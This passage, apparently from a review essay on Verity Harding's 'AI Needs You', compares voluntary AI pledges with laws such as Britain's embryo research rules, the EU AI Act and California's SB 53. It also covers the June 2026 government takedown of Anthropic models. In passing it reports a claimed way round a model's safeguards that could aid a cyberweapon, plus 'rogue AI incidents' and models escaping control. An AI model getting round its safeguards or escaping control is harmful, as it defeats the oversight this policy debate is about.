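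A second argument is that voluntary practice lets people try out a rule before a legislature makes it compulsory. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies can use the flexibility to pilot different ways of meeting a commitment. This is useful because the science of testing is unsettled. A law written in 2023 might have required every company to run tests that were obsolete a year later, whereas a company under a voluntary scheme can switch when it finds a better test. The argument is strong, but it depends on disclosure. If sixteen companies try sixteen ways of securing their weights and publish almost nothing about the results, legislators learn very little from the trial.

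The third argument is expertise, and Harding accepts much of it. She has seen how little some legislators know about technology, and she wants companies and governments to work together. Her argument doesn't require a parliament to design a red-teaming exercise. She can also accept voluntary promises as a stopgap, which is how the White House presented the 2023 commitments. Her objection applies when the stopgap becomes permanent, or when companies use their technical knowledge to claim authority over questions of value, such as how much risk other people should have to accept.

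Defenders of the commitments could reply that the realistic alternative in July 2023 was no commitments. That is probably true and a good reason to have signed them, but it does less to justify leaving out a reporting requirement. The companies could have agreed to one just as quickly, and it would have been little burden to them.

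## What Harding wants from governments and the public

Harding wants five things that a company can't supply by itself: limits that people accept as legitimate, a means of enforcing them, political leadership, agreement between states, and a say for the public. She doesn't list them this way, but they recur across the three histories in *AI Needs You*. Companies can help with all five, but each depends on the authority or consent of people who don't work for them. Her history of British IVF covers more of the five than the other two do.

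### The fourteen-day rule

Louise Brown, the first person conceived by IVF, was born in England in 1978. The technique gave researchers human embryos outside the body, and no British law governed what they could do with them. In 1982 the government appointed an advisory committee and chose a philosopher, Mary Warnock, to chair it. She had taught at Oxford, run a girls' school and led an inquiry into the education of children with special needs, as Graham recounts in *Mary Warnock*. Harding discussed the choice of a philosopher in her BCG Henderson Institute conversation. The choice fits Harding's argument against leaving questions of value to technical experts.

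In 1984 the committee recommended allowing licensed research on embryos for up to fourteen days after fertilisation. At about that point the primitive streak appears, the first trace of the body's axis, and the embryo can no longer split into twins. The limit was also easy to enforce because it only required counting days. Three of the sixteen members opposed all embryo research.

Parliament took six more years to legislate. In February 1985 MPs voted by 238 to 66 for a bill from Enoch Powell that would have stopped embryo research, but it ran out of parliamentary time. The following month the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a Voluntary Licensing Authority, whose members included lay people as well as doctors and scientists. It visited clinics and approved research projects, though it had no legal power to do so. The Human Fertilisation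 and Embryology Act 1990 replaced it with a statutory regulator, which began licensing in 1991.

Both systems used the fourteen-day limit, but they give different answers to the four questions about who controls a rule:

| | Voluntary authority, 1985–91 | 1990 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rule | The two professional bodies, following Warnock | Parliament, following Warnock |
| Who checks | The voluntary authority | A statutory regulator with inspectors |
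| What follows a breach | Loss of approval, and damage to a clinic's reputation | Up to ten years in prison |
| Who can withdraw it | The professional bodies; a clinic could also defy it | Parliament |

The regulator concluded in late 2024 that the limit should rise to 28 days, but it could only ask for a change in the law. The Act also gave outsiders a lasting role in the regulator. Its chair can't be a doctor or an embryo researcher, and people from those professions must be a minority of its members.

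Neither Harding's own summary of her book nor the detailed review in *Silicon Sovereigns* mentions the voluntary authority. The authority complicates her case, because it was a form of self-regulation that helped bring about a law. Doctors could show MPs a licensing system that was already working, and in April 1990 the Commons voted by 364 to 193 to let research continue. Scientists had also lobbied hard, so the authority was not the only reason for the result.

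But the doctors were in a different position from the companies that signed the White House commitments. An independent committee had already set their most important limit. Powell's bill had also shown that Parliament might ban the research altogether, and people are more likely to take self-regulation seriously when the alternative is a ban.

Harding argues that the clarity of the British rules encouraged investment, contrary to the usual complaint that regulation kills innovation. The 14-day limit became the de facto global standard, according to LSE's *Professor Emily Jackson cited in NYT discussion of the '14 Day Rule'* (2025). Harding also calls the legislation "the most innovative and world-leading scientific regulation of the century", which is hard to defend in a century that also produced modern drug licensing. The process was also slow, with twelve years between Brown's birth and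 the Act, while AI models now change substantially within months.

### Space, the internet and the trouble with analogies

Harding uses the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 as her example of political leadership and of agreement between rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to claim territory in space or put nuclear weapons in orbit, at a time when each could destroy the other. She credits Presidents Eisenhower, Kennedy and Johnson with balancing defence against cooperation. According to the Morning Star's review of *AI Needs You*, she uses the treaty to argue for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision.

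She returned to the comparison in her essay for the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an anthology her Cambridge project published in June. She accepts that competition between nations is inevitable, but objects that leaders who believe in a race will behave as if they were in one. In a passage quoted in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, she writes that "since no one knows where the finish line is", the only rule left is not to slow down or help anyone else.

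The treaty is encouraging, but the superpowers gave up fairly little by signing it. Missiles on the ground and in submarines could already reach their targets, so nuclear weapons in orbit offered a limited advantage. Governments expect much more from military AI, and inspectors would find a change in a drone's software harder to detect than a new missile silo.

Harding's third case is the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which coordinates the internet's names and addresses. Engineers, companies, governments and campaigners help make its decisions, and in 2016 the US government gave up its formal supervision. Harding admires the "unglamorous efforts by normal people in meeting rooms" that made this work. The case shows that a powerful state can hand over control of something valuable. However, as the Morning Star points out, ICANN regulates addresses, not what people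 do online. An AI body with an equally narrow job might keep a register of models but have no say over surveillance or weapons.

Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, finds all three examples curious. In *Silicon Sovereigns* he observes that private interests now drive space exploration, with Elon Musk dominant in the American programme, and that reproductive rights bitterly divide the United States. The internet's openness also helped companies build tools for surveillance. He would have preferred the examples of public utilities, such as water and electricity, or the limits on weapons of mass destruction.

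Harding has a decent reply to each of these objections. She is interested in the space treaty, which makes governments responsible for what their private companies do in space. The American fight over IVF arguably supports her case, because Britain had the Warnock committee and largely settled the matter. She also doesn't present the internet as a simple success, since her book covers its commercialisation and surveillance and describes AI as arriving "in an environment of shattered trust".

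Another of Chesterman's points is harder to answer. It was easier to agree on what lay beyond the purpose of fertility treatment because that purpose is unusually clear, whereas AI has thousands of purposes. Harding could reply that society should regulate AI's uses one at a time, as her distinction between recommending television and practising medicine implies. That works for an AI doctor but less well for a frontier model whose dangerous abilities come bundled with its useful ones. Legislators often use the computing power used in training as their equivalent of the fourteen-day limit, but although it is just as countable, it is a much cruder guide to what they are worried about.

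He also sees a "great man of history" thread in a book that is supposed to be about everybody. Her space chapter depends on three presidents, her IVF chapter on Warnock and Margaret Thatcher, and much of her internet history on Al Gore. Harding says openly that she wants "powerful political leadership", and her ICANN story is about people few readers would have heard of. But the objection is fair for IVF. The public could send the Warnock committee evidence and elect the MPs who voted on its report, but experts and politicians did most of the work. Her best case for a public say is therefore a case for a well-chosen committee answerable to Parliament, which is a more modest and practical idea.

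### Surveillance before extinction

Harding's most specific proposal is a crackdown on AI-enabled surveillance, where she thinks governments could make quick progress. She writes that schools, shops and private companies are free to use systems that monitor voices, analyse how people walk and read their facial expressions. Democracies could set an example by ruling out some uses of AI.

This order of priorities follows from her doubts that AI will cause human extinction. In *Beware the Squirrel*, subtitled "Why worries about AI killing us all are distracting from the real problems", Harding (2023) recalled hearing such warnings since at least 2016. She thought ChatGPT had revived them because it sounds human. She wrote that it would be easier and more dramatic to frighten readers, but "I just don't think that it's true." If she is right, a government that gives its limited attention to runaway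 AI will neglect existing problems such as the cameras in its schools.

The origin of a fear doesn't settle whether it is justified, and much has happened since May 2023. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, refers to a summer of "rogue AI incidents" and of employees warning of disaster. But Harding's larger argument doesn't depend on her being right about this. If society should decide what to guard against, it may decide that a small chance of catastrophe deserves strict rules, and her doubts would be one informed opinion among many.

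For ordinary readers, she recommends writing to elected representatives, talking to school officials and joining a union. Reviewers found this advice thin. One called it a rearguard action and complained that the book offers no meaningful suggestions for how governments could oversee AI. The Morning Star's reviewer says she never mentions the labour movement, which is hard to reconcile with her advice about unions, though organised workers do play little part in her histories. The four principles she gave the BCG Henderson Institute (peaceful intent, embracing limitations, purpose over profit, and societal trust) are even thinner, since nobody could enforce them as they stand.

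Chesterman explains that individual action so often disappoints because the users who care how companies behave have no leverage, and the companies that do have it have little reason to restrain themselves. Harding's advice on unions best meets this objection. Chesterman cites the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023, partly to stop studios using AI to replace them. Google's employees, who helped close its ethics council within a week, are another example. Harding's IVF chapter contains a fuller plan than her advice to readers, with an independent inquiry, a statute and a licensing body. She would have answered her reviewers better by saying what each of these should look like for AI.

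### Laws in place of pledges

Of the measures governments have since taken, the European Union's AI Act comes closest to what Harding wants on surveillance. Since February 2025 it has banned scraping images of faces from the internet to build facial recognition databases. It has also banned using AI to read employees' or pupils' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The act restricts police use of live facial recognition too, though civil liberties groups consider the exceptions too wide.

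The Act also requires much of what the White House commitments left voluntary. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them for serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Meta refused to sign the code but must still comply with the Act, whereas companies that declined the White House commitments had no duties under them.

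California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, converts pledges into law more directly. Large developers must publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they secure unreleased model weights. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation if they fail to follow it. Companies still write much of the rule themselves, so the law improves enforcement but gives the public only a little more control. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Hashim lists Illinois's SB 315 alongside these two laws.

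These state laws focus on catastrophic risks, which Harding ranks low, and Congress may override them. A bipartisan draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The two representatives introduced a version in July as the FRONTIER Act, which would still override state laws on frontier AI.

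### When the state is the problem

In her book, Harding hoped that the United States would lead on AI as it had on space. Chesterman replies that Donald Trump's second term offers little prospect of this, and he is plainly right. By 2026 Harding was calling instead for a coalition of middle powers. In her conversation with Khalili, she gave the example of Canada, France, Japan, South Korea, India and the UK. India would bring scale, Britain talent and start-ups, and Canada critical minerals. Together they would have more leverage than any has alone, and wouldn't have to follow Washington or Beijing. In a paper for Harding's project, *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, Liu (2026) makes a similar case.

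Such a coalition could set conditions for selling AI in its members' markets, which would matter to any company that wanted customers there. It would have much less influence over what American laboratories build or how the American government uses it. Its members also compete for investment, and each would be tempted to make a separate deal.

The best argument for the idea is how the US government treated Anthropic in June 2026. On 9 June the company released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a restricted version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Three days later, administration officials called the company and gave it 90 minutes to take the models down, citing a security concern they did not define, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). At 5:21 that afternoon, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic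 had no reliable way to sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

The two sides disagree about what justified this, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had found a way round Fable's safeguards that could help make a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow and had exposed a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. The Commerce Department's earlier tests had found no significant concerns. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after what Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described as two weeks of work to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

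The order removed a model worldwide within hours, which no pledge could have done. But officials wrote the rule without publishing a standard, judged the evidence themselves, and could withdraw the order at any time. Rozenshtein thinks the legal basis was plausible, at least on its face, and argues that Congress needs to supply proper standards and a defined process. The episode also showed how little say customers in London or Tokyo had.

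Harding told Khalili that the arms-race framing would end in "excessive government control and centralization of power", with smaller countries reduced to vassals. Khalili reports that she regarded the export controls as a symptom. Her concern is consistent with her call for regulation, since the fourteen-day rule also limited officials, who had to apply a law that Parliament had debated in public. But letting governments decide is only part of her argument, because a minister acting alone can be as unaccountable as a chief executive.

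Anthropic responded by drafting a law. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October, while the company was circulating it in Congress. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The risk would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control, and threaten either more than $1 billion in damage or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to prove its case in a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

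After what happened in June, a company could reasonably want a judge involved. If the bill had been law, officials would have had to produce their evidence, and they would probably have lost if Anthropic's account was accurate. But the draft protects developers in ways that the events of June don't justify. Independent evaluators would need no licence, and the companies they assess could pay them. According to Hashim, the court would have to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer, but would not have to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe, so stricter rules would require another Act of Congress. The bill would also override the main state laws on frontier AI.

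Harding isn't known to have commented on the draft bill. By her reasoning, a company may propose a law, and elected legislators may reject it. The secrecy is harder to defend, because the public learned of the bill's contents only through a leak. Within days, critics had persuaded Anthropic to promise to rewrite the bill's wording on state laws, which the company conceded was "not precise enough".
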